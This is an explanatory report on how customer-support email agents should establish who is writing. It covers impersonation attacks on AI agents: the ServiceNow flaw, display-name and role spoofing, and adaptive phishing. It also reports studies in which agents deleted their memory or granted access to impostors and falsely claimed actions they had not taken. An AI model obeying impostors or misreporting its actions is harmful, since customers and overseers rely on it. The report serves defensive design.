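| Stage | Genuine requests left | False requests left | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 19,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| After the name match | 19,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| After the added check | 18,050 | 10 | About 1 in 1,800 |

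The odds that a request is genuine start at 19 to 1. The added check has a likelihood ratio of 95, so the odds rise to 1,805 to 1 for a request that passes. The check also turns away 950 real customers, who will need another way to prove who they are.

The final figure depends heavily on the assumed share of false requests. If impostors made only 1 in 1,000 requests, about 1 in 95,000 of the requests that passed the same check would be false, compared with 1 in 1,000 of those that passed the name match. The false acceptance rate must also hold for the impostors the company actually faces. It will rise if they can try the check repeatedly or learn how to pass it.

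A strict name match can slightly increase the share of accepted requests that are false. Real customers use nicknames, change their names when they marry and make typing errors, while an impostor may copy the name from an invoice. If the match rejected 5 per cent of genuine requests and no false ones, that share would rise from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 19.

Name matching stops impostors who don't know any customer's name and have to guess. This protection is weak because colleagues, suppliers and relatives know the customer's name.

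### What an email address, postcode or order number adds

A further detail can help the agent choose between customers with the same name. If 1 customer in 2,000 lives in a given postcode, and postcodes are independent of names, a matching postcode raises the odds that the agent has the correct Maria Lopez from about 1:10 to about 200:1. Harris Health's *Patient Identification* policy has a similar rule for patients. Staff ask for name and date of birth, and if several patients share both, staff use the medical record number, address or other information.

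Matching a person to a record in a large list may require several details. HealthITAnalytics quotes an analysis of a database of 80 million records, where matching on name, birth date and zip code still produced nearly 1,000 false matches. The organisation behind the analysis also needed the last four digits of the Social Security number to identify everyone without ambiguity.

A detail that resolves a duplicate authenticates the writer only if an impostor cannot learn or forge it.

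| Detail | How well it separates customers | How an impostor could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Well, unless a couple or an office shares one | By forging the From address, if the company doesn't check it, or by typing the address in the text |
| Postcode | Partly, since neighbours share it | From an envelope, a business website or a directory |
| Order number | Very well, if the company never reuses one | From an invoice, a delivery note or a forwarded confirmation |

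Against an impostor who holds the customer's invoice, an order number has a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as her name.

Several details from one document are also weaker evidence of identity than they seem. Suppose that half the impostors have seen an invoice showing the customer's postcode and order number, that the other half know neither, and that all real customers can give both. Asking for the postcode alone halves the number of false requests in the earlier example, from 1,000 to 500, so 1 in 39 of the remaining requests is false. Asking for the order number as well removes no more impostors, because those who know the postcode also know the order number. Software that treated the two answers as independent would halve the number again and report that 1 in 77 is false.

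A company that accepts such a detail as proof is in effect asking a knowledge question, which protects the account only while outsiders don't know the answer.

### The ServiceNow flaw

A flaw in ServiceNow, a platform large organisations use for IT support and other internal services, shows what can happen when software accepts an identifier as proof of identity. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for such platforms, found the flaw (CVE-2025-12420) and described it in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*.

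ServiceNow lets people use its chatbot from outside programs such as Slack. When a message arrives, the platform has to establish that it comes from an approved program and which user wrote it. In the affected components, both steps were weak:

1. The outside program authenticated with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer organisation. Anyone who obtained it could therefore send messages to any organisation where the components were active.
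2. The platform then linked the sender to a user account automatically. It required only a valid email address and asked for no second proof, such as a code from the user's phone.

An outsider with the secret could therefore impersonate any user by supplying that user's email address. The address identified the right account, but the platform then gave the sender that user's permissions without authenticating the sender. This bypassed the organisation's own login protections, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides a password.

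According to AppOmni, the identity fault would have carried relatively little risk by itself, because an outsider could send messages but couldn't see the replies. AI agents made it critical, since an outsider could get them to act with the impersonated user's permissions. Costello demonstrated this by having an agent create an administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation first, but accepted it from the same unauthenticated sender.

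AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. It also provided updates to organisations that run their own, replaced the shared credentials and removed the powerful agent that Costello had used. The public catalogue entry, GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026 and gives ServiceNow's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw 9.8, using an older version of the scoring system.

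Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow told customers it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded none as of 14 January 2026. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Costello told TechInformed for *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*, conversation logs don't show whether the user who started a conversation was an impostor. An investigator would need other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address. Fadilpašić (2026), in *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, describes a later incident in which someone apparently did exploit a ServiceNow fault to reach customer data.

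The ServiceNow flaw affected users of a business platform, but a customer-support email agent makes the same mistake if it takes an address from the text of a message and opens the matching account. AppOmni advises organisations to require multi-factor authentication before linking an outside identity to an account. It warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the script that creates the link must also perform the check.

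### Rules for the lookup

The agent should search on a unique key, preferably the customer number, and the database should not allow two records to have the same number. An email address can also work if it has passed the sender checks and appears in only one record. The agent should not use a name as a key, however closely it matches.

Even a search by email address can find several records, and established products handle this differently. Microsoft explains that Dynamics 365, its customer-management software, by default links the sender to the first active record in a fixed order of record types, with employees ahead of customer contacts. If two contacts share an address, Microsoft says in its FAQ, the software normally chooses the one created first. But a record that belongs to the employee whose mailbox received the message takes precedence, so the same email can be linked to different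 customers in different mailboxes.

This default avoids delaying messages, and an employee who knows the customers may notice a mistake. An agent would base all its later actions on the mistake. Administrators can turn on a setting that leaves the sender unresolved when several records match, and a company that connects an agent to Dynamics 365 should use it. SAP's *Reason "Multiple matching contacts were found" Is Shown* describes a case in which SAP Cloud for Customer already does this, setting the email aside with that reason and creating no ticket.

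The lookup should therefore return one of three explicit results:

| Result | What the agent receives | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| One record | The record number | Continues, but treats the writer as unauthenticated |
| No record | "No match" | Answers general questions and asks for a customer number |
| Several records | "Several matches", without the records | Asks for a customer number or passes the message to an employee |

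When several records match, the agent should not see them, because it might choose one or mention another customer's details in its reply. Its reply should be the same whether no records match or several do. Otherwise a stranger could find out whether the company has customers with a particular name.

Approximate matching is still useful to employees, who can compare the records themselves. When a customer's name is misspelled, a search tool can suggest similar names. Employees should also merge duplicates, because a customer with two records will keep producing "several matches" until they do. Duplicates make up roughly 5 to 10 per cent of hospital electronic records, according to the study of record linkage in four databases.

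## Why the language model should not judge who is writing

When the lookup returns a single record, the agent has identified which customer the message concerns, but it has no evidence that this customer wrote it. An instruction such as "help only genuine customers" leaves that question to the language model. The model reads the whole message and can often recognise a scam, but it relies on text that the sender largely controls. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models accepted copied names, forged consent and the results of identity tests that they had made up themselves.

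### What reaches the model

A mail server can examine the connection a message arrived on, the envelope sender, the signature and the DNS records. The model normally sees none of these. The agent's software selects a few fields and adds them to the model's input as text. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), for example, tested email agents that received the sender, the subject, the body and any links. If the software drops the mail server's results, a forged message and a genuine one can reach the model as identical text.

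Models can also overlook sender details that do reach them. In *Your AI Just Got Catphished*, Sadek and Kuznetsov (2025) tested connectors, the software that links an AI assistant to a mailbox. They sent a message from an outside domain with a chief executive's name and email address in the display name. When summarising the message, the assistants took the display name as the sender's identity and ignored the real domain. In a few cases the model noticed the odd display name, but the spoof still worked when the email included a line telling the model to ignore the headers. Sadek and Kuznetsov report the same result across several models and connectors but give no counts. Their employer, Alice, sells AI security products.

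In Alice's test, the model's input included the true address, so a more careful model could have caught the deception. But if the address itself is forged and the check results are missing, nothing in the input reveals the forgery.

An email address can mislead the model even when the model reads it correctly. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls a domain can put anything before the @ sign. An impostor can therefore put a customer's name in the address, as in maria.lopez@impostor.example, as well as in the display name and the signature. The model may count these three matches as separate evidence of identity, although the impostor typed all of them.

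### How a model infers who is speaking

Without a reliable signal of who is writing, a model relies on names, tone and context. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how much context can matter. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to mislead AI agents that had their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of a computer. One agent, which ran on Kimi K2.5, had an owner called Chris. When a researcher asked it for sensitive information about other people, it refused and referred the researcher to Chris.

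The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. The agent refused again, because Discord gives every user a permanent ID and the researcher's had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent could not see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner, mainly because of the name and the tone. On the researcher's instructions it deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access.

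The agent had no rule in either channel for identifying its owner. It caught the first impersonation attempt because the conversation happened to contain the same ID under two names. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services that lack one, such as email. The nearest equivalent in email is an address that has passed DMARC. If the agent keeps no record of earlier refusals, each new email thread resembles the new private channel. The study was exploratory, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

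Models can also mistake which participant in a conversation produced a piece of text. A model reads everything as one long sequence, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the results of tool calls. Special markers separate the parts, and the software prevents outside text from producing a real marker, so a model could always find the source of a passage by looking back to the last real marker. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) found that models also go by writing style and by ordinary text that looks like a marker. The paper uses the term "role spoofing" for attacks that exploit this to make text from elsewhere pass as the user's.

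The first test used AgentDojo, an existing test environment for prompt injection. Each harmful task appeared once as a real request from the user and once inside a tool result, disguised as a user's message. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8 per cent of the real requests and 47.8 per cent of the disguised ones. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6 per cent of the real requests and 29.7 per cent of the disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished them best, but it still carried out 22.0 per cent of the disguised requests, against 34.8 per cent of the real ones. In a second test with harmless everyday tasks, the disguise worked more than 95 per cent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 per cent.

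The AgentDojo test let the attacker insert any characters, while a real email tool might filter some of them out. Edelman and colleagues also imitated the agent's user, not a company's verification software. But the result suggests that if a company's software tells a support agent's model in plain text that a customer has passed an identity check, the model may not reliably distinguish that message from a similar line in an impostor's email.

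### When the model runs its own identity check

A model that can't tell who is writing could ask questions to find out. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examined what happens when the model both writes the questions and marks the answers. Abbas and Xu told five models that the user had helped develop them, and none accepted this. The user then asked each model to write ten questions that only a real developer could answer. Abbas and Xu prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, then asked for a verdict.

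| Model | Set a test? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | No | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Yes, but as a test of knowledge only | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Yes | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Accepted as its developer |

The models received nothing that could prove identity between their refusal and their acceptance. Some questions concerned undisclosed datasets and internal tools, and the models had no record to check the answers against. They accepted answers that were detailed and sounded expert.

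The false verdicts did not widen the user's access. Qwen and Mistral replied that the new status brought no extra permissions, and Llama still refused to reveal server names or passwords for other software. However, Abbas and Xu tested only chat assistants, not an agent that could act on its verdict. They warn that the mistake becomes serious when software copies the word "verified" into an agent's memory or a tool call. The study also reports only one outcome per model, so it can't show how consistently each would behave.

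Unlike these assistants, a support agent can compare an answer with the customer's record, so asking for the date of the last order is an ordinary knowledge question. The developer problem returns if the agent improvises, for example by asking the writer of the Lopez message what her company usually buys and accepting any reply that sounds plausible.

Models also accept false reports that someone else has given permission. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025), one AI agent, the defender, held a person's private information while another, the attacker, tried to extract it through simulated email and messaging programs. A further model repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions, keeping what worked, and then did the same for the defender. The researchers scored each run by how much leaked and how soon, from zero if nothing leaked to 100 per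 cent if everything leaked in the defender's first action.

| Attacker's method | Defender's instructions | Average leak score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Basic | 3.4% |
| Claims to have consent and invents urgency | Basic | 76.0% |
| The same | Get explicit consent from the person concerned | 2.5% |
| Poses as that person and sends the consent | The same | 42.2% |
| The same | Verify the sender at every step and contact the person if necessary | 7.1% |

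The figures come from five scenarios, each run 20 times, with every agent using GPT-4.1 mini. In the fourth row, the attacker sent the "consent" from its own account. Zhang and Yang remark that this would never fool a person, though they did not test it on people. The strict instructions in the last row worked much better because they made the defender check who had sent each message. If the attacker had forged the From address, that check would have found less evidence of the deception.

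Zhang and Yang then tried the impersonation on a real Outlook mailbox, with GPT-5.1 operating a web browser. The agent accepted the false consent in three of five attempts and revealed a mental-health diagnosis. It flagged the message as suspicious in the other two. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the fault can also occur outside the simulation and in a newer model.

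A model that has verification tools may not use them. *SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) presents a benchmark in which a simulated fraudster talks to a personal assistant that can make payments, look up contacts and call relatives. All 11 models tested verified less than a third of the checkable claims they met, even when they had the tools to do so. Some also reported actions they had not taken, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such false reports in the Chinese half of the benchmark, which has 160 tasks. If a support agent writes "I have verified your identity", an auditor should therefore check the log for the corresponding tool call.

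### Why a proven identity can mislead a model

Even when the company has established who sent a message, telling the model may lead it to examine the request less carefully. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in teams of AI agents in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. A lead agent divided work among four others, one of which had a harmful goal. The lead agent saw a label for each, such as its model family. It obtained the harmful agent's response in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6 per cent when they were reversed.

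An obvious remedy is to prove that the labels are genuine, which Mao and colleagues call attestation. They tested it with one lead model, MiniMax-M3, in three programs that run agents. The table gives their score for harm at the end of a task, where a higher score is worse.

| Program | No added defence | Labels proved genuine | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
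| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

Harm rose with attestation in all three programs, though barely in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation keeps the label and makes it more credible. They may be right, but the table only partly supports this, because hiding the labels also raised harm in two programs. Some other measures improved with attestation. In Pi, for instance, the score for overlooking a risk fell from 23.1 to 15.1.

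Although the experiment concerned labels on software rather than customers, the same reasoning applies to email. Attestation proved which model an agent ran on, but the danger came from the agent's goal. Similarly, if an impostor uses Maria Lopez's own mailbox to request a change to her bank account, the email will pass DMARC. A model given the label "sender verified" may treat it as a reason to comply.

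### How far the results carry over to customer service

Most of these experiments used personal assistants, chatbots or teams of agents. A personal assistant serves one owner, so it can treat everyone else as an outsider. A support agent has to help strangers, nearly all of whom claim to be customers, so it can't treat that claim as suspicious in itself. In this respect its task is harder than the one the Discord agent failed.

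In other respects a support agent is safer. It seldom needs control of a whole computer, so an impostor could not make it delete its own memory as the Discord agent did. It can also check customer records, whereas the models in Abbas and Xu's study could not check developer records. Some attacks in the other studies needed a long conversation, but an impostor can have one with an agent that answers every email.

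The closest evidence comes from *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for agents. In one group of tests, a support agent could issue refunds, change the email address on an account and use tools to verify customers. An attack counted as successful if, for example, the agent issued a refund without verification. Across 14 models, attacks succeeded in 4.0 per cent of attempts when no customer took part in the conversation and in 16.9 per cent when another model played an active customer.

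The group contains only three tasks, and several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are old, so a company should not take 16.9 per cent as an estimate for its own agent. The rise from 4.0 per cent is more informative. Aleksandrov and colleagues changed several conditions at once, so they can't tell which caused the rise, but a company that tests its agent only with single prepared messages could easily underestimate the problem.

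### What a model can notice

Language models are often good at recognising fraud, and an agent that did not use this ability would be less safe. Tan and colleagues gave six models phishing emails from public collections, and all six handled every email safely, without complying with any malicious request. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study sometimes referred suspicious emails to their owners, and in another case they recognised an attempt at manipulation and refused. In He and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 resisted about five out of six frauds.

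Tan and colleagues then used a separate model to adapt the emails to each model's weaknesses. It wrote new emails, observed how the agent responded and revised its method. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash remained fairly resistant, but the other four did much worse. Qwen3.7-Plus's combined failure score rose from 0.12 to 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The researchers also tried a general version of the method on nine other models, four of which recognised fewer than 10 per cent of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45 per cent.

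Emails that presented the request as the next step in work already under way were more likely to succeed, while those that showed signs of authority and urgency were more likely to be detected. GPT-5.4 recognised a quarter of the emails written with the general method, but all of them when the researchers replaced the appeal to existing work with authority and urgency. A study by He and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, which fell for 35.0 per cent of ordinary frauds but only 15.6 per cent of those that also openly told it to ignore its safety rules.

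The Lopez message is the quieter type. It mentions a recent order, gives an everyday reason and sets no deadline. A model trained to spot threats and pressure may not flag it, and the message may be legitimate.

The model's judgement is more useful when it flags a message as odd than when it doesn't, because an impostor can try to make a message look normal but gains nothing by making it look suspicious. If the model flags a message, the agent can ask for an extra check or pass the case to an employee, though a false alarm will delay a real customer. If the model flags nothing, the agent should still make every check that the request would otherwise need.

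### Whether better prompts or models would be enough

Safety instructions can greatly reduce fraud. When He et al. added a safety prompt to GPT-5.4, the share of Chinese tasks in which fraud succeeded fell from 18.1 to 0.6 per cent, or one task in 160. That result alone is not enough to conclude that the problem is solved.

The same prompt did much less against fraudsters who also inserted instructions to the model. They succeeded in 68.8 per cent of tasks without the prompt and in 45.0 per cent with it. For another model, GLM-5, the prompt reduced the success rate of ordinary fraud from 61.8 to 36.9 per cent, but the number of false reports of completed actions in the model's output rose from 187 to 221. All the tasks in the benchmark are attacks, so it doesn't measure how many honest requests the prompt would have blocked.

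The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. Zhang and Yang's final instructions, which they had developed on GPT-4.1 mini, reduced the leak score of the larger GPT-4.1 from 6.8 per cent to zero. On the smaller GPT-4.1 nano the score fell only from 17.1 to 16.1 per cent, and on Qwen3-32B it rose from 9.4 to 11.6 per cent. A company that changes its model can't assume that an identity prompt will keep working.

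A test may also overstate how well a prompt works. One plausible way to spot phishing is to have the model compare the sender's domain with the domains of the links in the message. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that the two matched in 98.4 per cent of the legitimate emails in its benchmark. Prompts built on this rule therefore raised few false alarms there, but many more on legitimate emails that linked to other domains.

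Better models will remove some of these faults. With basic instructions, GPT-4.1 had a leak score of 16.5 per cent on Zhang and Yang's larger set of 100 scenarios, compared with 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on suitable examples may entirely solve the role spoofing they studied, but their own attempt shows why this could take time. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading wording and another to resist imitation markers, and each gained little or no protection against the other trick. They had more success with a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags text the model is wrongly treating as the user's. The detector requires access to the model's internals, and it does not detect an email that merely claims to come from a customer.

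No improvement of this kind adds evidence that is missing from the text. Suppose an impostor forges Lopez's address and sends the exact message she would have sent, and the software gives the model no results from any checks. Let *a* be the probability that the model accepts this text as hers. The model has no other input, so *a* is the same whoever sent it. For such messages, the false acceptance rate is *a* and the false rejection rate is 1 − *a*, so the two always add up to 100 per cent.

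A lenient model might accept 90 per cent of these messages, whether Lopez or the impostor sent them. A strict prompt might reduce this to 10 per cent, but the model would then reject 90 per cent of Lopez's real messages. Neither setting makes an accepted message more likely to be genuine. A more capable model would report that it cannot tell who sent the message, as Claude and ChatGPT did in Abbas and Xu's test.

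A good model will catch careless impostors, which is useful because real impostors rarely write exactly what the customer would have written. They make mistakes, use the wrong tone or ask for something unusual. But an impostor can revise the text, as the adapted phishing emails show. Someone who has broken into Lopez's mailbox can also copy the style and subject of her earlier messages.

A builder could instead give the model the missing evidence, such as the DMARC result, and the model could then distinguish a genuine message from a forged one. But the mail server would have supplied that evidence, and the rule for using it is simple enough for ordinary software to apply consistently. A model might misread the result or follow a contrary instruction in the email. Abbas and Xu similarly argue that a model without a trusted identity signal should answer "cannot verify", and that nothing it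 writes should create or change a user's authenticated identity.

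## Sorting requests by the harm an impostor could do

A supplier needs proof of identity when a mistake about who is writing could hurt someone, and it should decide in advance which requests those are. It can tell anyone its opening hours. If it demanded proof from everyone, it would spend money on harmless questions and turn away some real customers.

NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* sets out a procedure for choosing identity checks. US federal agencies must follow it for their online services, and other organisations can use it too. An organisation following it describes what each group of users can do, estimates the harm an impostor could do as one of them, and chooses checks to match. It then adjusts the checks to account for the risks they create, such as collecting too much personal data or shutting out genuine users, and keeps measuring how well they work.

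NIST wrote the procedure for services that people sign in to. A company could adapt it to an email agent like this:

1. List every record the agent can read, every field it can change and every kind of reply it can send. Start from the agent's tools, because an impostor may ask for something that no customer has ever requested.
2. For each item, write down the worst an impostor could do with it and who would suffer. NIST includes people who never use the service themselves.
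3. Assign the item to one of four groups: public information, internal routing, disclosure or changes. If two groups fit, choose the one with the stricter check.
4. Set the minimum evidence for each group, then compare it with the law and with the cost of checking.
5. Repeat the exercise whenever the agent gets a new tool, and revise it in the light of actual fraud and complaints.

### Four groups of requests

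| Group | Examples | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Opening hours, list prices, the returns policy | None |
| Internal routing | Passing a complaint to the right department, with at most a standard acknowledgement to the sender | None, but the case must carry a note that the sender is unauthenticated |
| Disclosure of personal or account data | Order history, a copy of an invoice, whether someone is a customer | For minor details, a message that passes DMARC from an address on the customer's record, answered only at that address. For anything more sensitive, a sign-in or a code sent to a contact on file |
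| Changes to money, contact details or access | A refund to a new bank account, a new phone number, a password reset, an extra user on the account | A fresh confirmation of this particular request, by a route that doesn't depend on the mailbox it came from |

The minimum check for minor details is debatable. If the supplier sends a delivery date to the address on Maria Lopez's record, someone who forged that address but can't read her mail learns nothing. An intruder in her mailbox would see the date, but could probably find it in her order confirmation anyway. That argument doesn't apply to her full order history or her bank details. NIST is stricter and expects multi-factor authentication whenever users can view any personal information. A company that already has a customer portal can meet that standard by keeping account data out of email and asking customers to sign in.

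### Legal minimums

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them. According to *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, a company must be able to identify and authenticate the person who asks. The GDPR doesn't prescribe a method. A company with reasonable doubts about who is asking may request more information, but the check must be proportionate to the type of data and the damage that a wrong disclosure could do.

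The EDPB's examples illustrate which identity checks are proportionate. An electricity company may send a one-time code to the mobile number that a caller gave when she opened her account. An online shop asks for too much if it demands an identity document from a customer who could log in to a password-protected account. The EDPB considers copies of identity documents generally inappropriate, though they may be justified where a company handles health data, for example.

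Regulators have fined companies for both weak and excessive identity checks. In 2025, Germany's data protection commissioner fined Vodafone €30 million for weak authentication across its online portal and hotline, which let outsiders access customers' eSIM profiles, the digital versions of SIM cards (BfDI, 2025). Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests* reports fines of €240,000 in Spain and €525,000 in the Netherlands for demanding excessive proof of identity.

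A company can also break the law if its email agent fails to recognise an access request. The customer doesn't have to mention the GDPR, so "What information do you have about me?" is enough. The EDPB expects a company to make all reasonable efforts to pass on a request that arrives at its general address, and the one-month deadline for responding normally runs from receipt. If the agent files the question under general enquiries, the company may miss the deadline.

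These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed letting companies refuse, delay or charge for access requests they consider abusive, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights group that opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that the proposal was still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026.

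Some industries also have rules about moving money. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, requires them to have and enforce procedures for transfers out of customer accounts (*Verification of Instructions to Transmit or Withdraw Assets from Customer Accounts*). It issued a further notice, *Verification of Emailed Instructions to Transmit or Withdraw Assets From Customer Accounts* (2012), after thieves sent instructions from customers' hacked mailboxes. Some firms had tried to verify an instruction by phone, failed, and released the money anyway. According to Investment Executive, FINRA recommended that firms have a method for verifying that the customer sent the email.

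### The harms of misrouting

Routing a request is safer than answering it because the sender learns nothing about the account and an employee can still stop a false request. But the employee may assume that someone has already checked the request because it comes from the company's own system.

Brokerage firms have lost money in a similar way without any AI. BrokeAndBroker's *Echoes of A Stockbroker's Mind For A Hacker On A Wire* describes a Morgan Stanley broker who falsely told his assistant that he had spoken to a customer about an emailed transfer request, and the assistant processed it. The request came from someone who had hacked the customer's mailbox, and the firm later recovered the $30,460. In BrokeAndBroker's *Wells Fargo Associate Duped By Email Scam*, the impostor wrote from an address unknown to the firm that contained the customer's name. An associate made the transfer without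 calling the customer and allegedly recorded that he had recognised the customer's voice.

Both men reportedly lied about making a check, but an agent can mislead a colleague without saying anything false. The company should therefore have its software add a fixed line, such as "Sender not authenticated", to each forwarded case and leave out the customer's records. An employee who needs the records can open them separately. Before disclosing or changing anything, the employee should make the same check the agent would have needed to make.

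A case sent to the wrong department can also delay an urgent complaint.

Automatic replies can also reveal who is a customer. If an impostor signs an email "Maria Lopez" and the agent responds, "Thank you, Maria. We have told your account manager," the impostor learns that she is a customer. This matters little for an office supplier but could matter a great deal for a debt adviser or a clinic. The GDPR's right of access includes confirmation that a company holds data about someone, so the company should treat that confirmation as a disclosure. A safe acknowledgement confirms only that the message has arrived and is identical for customers and strangers.

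Even a neutral acknowledgement can reach the wrong person. KrebsOnSecurity (October 2025) described receiving thousands of ticket notifications within a few hours from companies that use Zendesk. The companies let anyone open a support ticket under any email address, and their systems automatically emailed that address. The notifications included the attacker's subject line, so threats and insults arrived from the domains of well-known companies. TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign* reports similar abuse involving Discord, Dropbox and others. To prevent this, a company can verify the address before it replies, leave out the sender's subject line and limit how many acknowledgements one address can receive.

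### What a check costs and saves

Suppose the supplier receives 10,000 emails a month. Of these, 400 are sensitive because they ask for account data or a change, and 4 of those come from impostors. If each false request that succeeds costs $5,000, the expected loss without any checks is 4 × $5,000, or $20,000 a month. These figures are invented, and a company would need to substitute its own.

Suppose a check costs $2 per request, misses 1 per cent of impostors and turns away 5 per cent of real customers, at a cost of $15 each in staff work and lost goodwill.

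| Cost of checking the 400 sensitive requests | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Making the check | 400 × $2 | $800 |
| Turning away real customers | 396 × 5% × $15 | $297 |
| Missing impostors | 4 × 1% × $5,000 | $200 |
| **Total** | | **$1,297** |

The check reduces the monthly cost from $20,000 to about $1,300. If the company also applied it to the 9,600 routine emails, it would pay another $19,200 for the checks. At the same failure rate, it would turn away about 480 more customers, which would cost another $7,200. The extra checks would prevent very little harm, since an impostor who asks about opening hours can't do much with the answer.

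The conclusion for sensitive requests depends on how much a successful impostor costs. This table changes only that figure:

| Loss per successful false request | Monthly cost without the check | Monthly cost with the check |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $400 | $1,101 |
| $277 | $1,108 | $1,108 |
| $5,000 | $20,000 | $1,297 |
| $108,000 | $432,000 | $5,417 |

The check costs more than it saves when the potential loss is below about $277. The highest loss figure, $108,000, comes from a disciplinary case in Lewis Roca's *Wire Transfer Fraud Financial Losses and Regulatory Sanctions*, in which a broker's firm made transfers totalling that amount on an impostor's emailed instructions. With losses of that size, the impostors who get past the check account for $4,320 of the $5,417, so the company has good reason to pay for a stronger check on large payments.

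The same figures can be used to decide whether to check a single type of request. Let *p* be the probability that a request is false and *L* the loss if it succeeds. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.99 × *p* × *L* and costs $2, plus up to $0.75 for the chance of turning away a real customer. It therefore saves money when *p* × *L* is more than about $2.78. For the sensitive requests in the example, *p* × *L* is 1 per cent of $5,000, or $50.

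A company should make this calculation separately for disclosures and for changes, because an average can hide a cheap type of request among expensive ones. The calculation includes only the company's own costs, so it may leave out the harm to a customer whose private data reaches a stranger. The legal minimums apply even when a check costs the company more than it saves.

### Why a change of contact details needs the strictest check

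For a support agent, contact details deserve the same protection as money because later checks depend on them. This includes a new phone number, even though it looks like a minor correction. NIST's descriptions of its levels, however, don't single out contact details, and they list changes to personal information below changes to financial details.

Suppose an impostor persuades the agent to replace Lopez's phone number. A week later, the impostor asks for her refunds to go to a new bank account. The supplier sends a code to the number on file, and the impostor reads it out and passes the check. Any warning sent to that number also goes to the impostor. If all four impostors in the monthly example did this first, the check would stop none of them. The company would lose the full $20,000, plus the roughly $1,100 that the check and the real customers it turned away would cost.

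An AI support tool at Meta, Instagram's owner, failed in much this way in 2026. Attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking the chatbot to use the attackers' email addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. Meta said that, because of a bug in a separate part of the software, the system did not compare the address in the request with the one on the account. It therefore sent password-reset links to the addresses the requesters supplied instead of the ones on file.

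According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May and affected 20,225 people. Meta said the number could be lower because the real owners may have requested some of the password resets. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reports that the intruders could reach private messages, dates of birth and linked accounts. Accounts with two-factor authentication were safe from this attack, because a new password wasn't enough to log in.

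### Requests that change or mix groups

A conversation can begin with public information and end with a change to an account. Someone might ask about the returns policy, then whether a refund is on its way, and then whether it could go to a different bank. The agent should therefore reassess which group the request belongs to before each reply and tool call. Willing (2026), in *When AI Agents Take Actions*, recommends step-up verification, an extra identity check when an agent attempts something sensitive, even if the user has already logged in. She acknowledges that this slows the service and may annoy genuine customers. Sorting requests limits the delay to conversations that need the extra check.

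A one-word answer can disclose data. If someone asks, "Is my refund still going to the account ending in 4471?", a "yes" confirms part of a bank account number. The agent should treat a request to confirm a detail like a request to reveal it.

One email may also contain several requests. Lopez might ask for the supplier's holiday hours, a copy of an invoice and a change to her delivery address. The agent can give the hours at once and ask her to verify her identity for the other two requests. That reply must not mention the invoice amount or her current address. If she passes only the check required for disclosing information, the agent can send the invoice but must leave the delivery address unchanged.

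A language model is useful for sorting such requests, but it shouldn't make the final decision. Microsoft's *Use Copilot Studio to create a customer inquiry agent* describes a demonstration design in which an agent uses AI to classify a customer's question, retrieves information such as account status and recent transactions, drafts a personalised response, and either sends it or hands the case to an employee. The six listed steps include no identity check. If a company added one only for questions that the model labelled sensitive, a sensitive question that the model mislabelled would skip the check.

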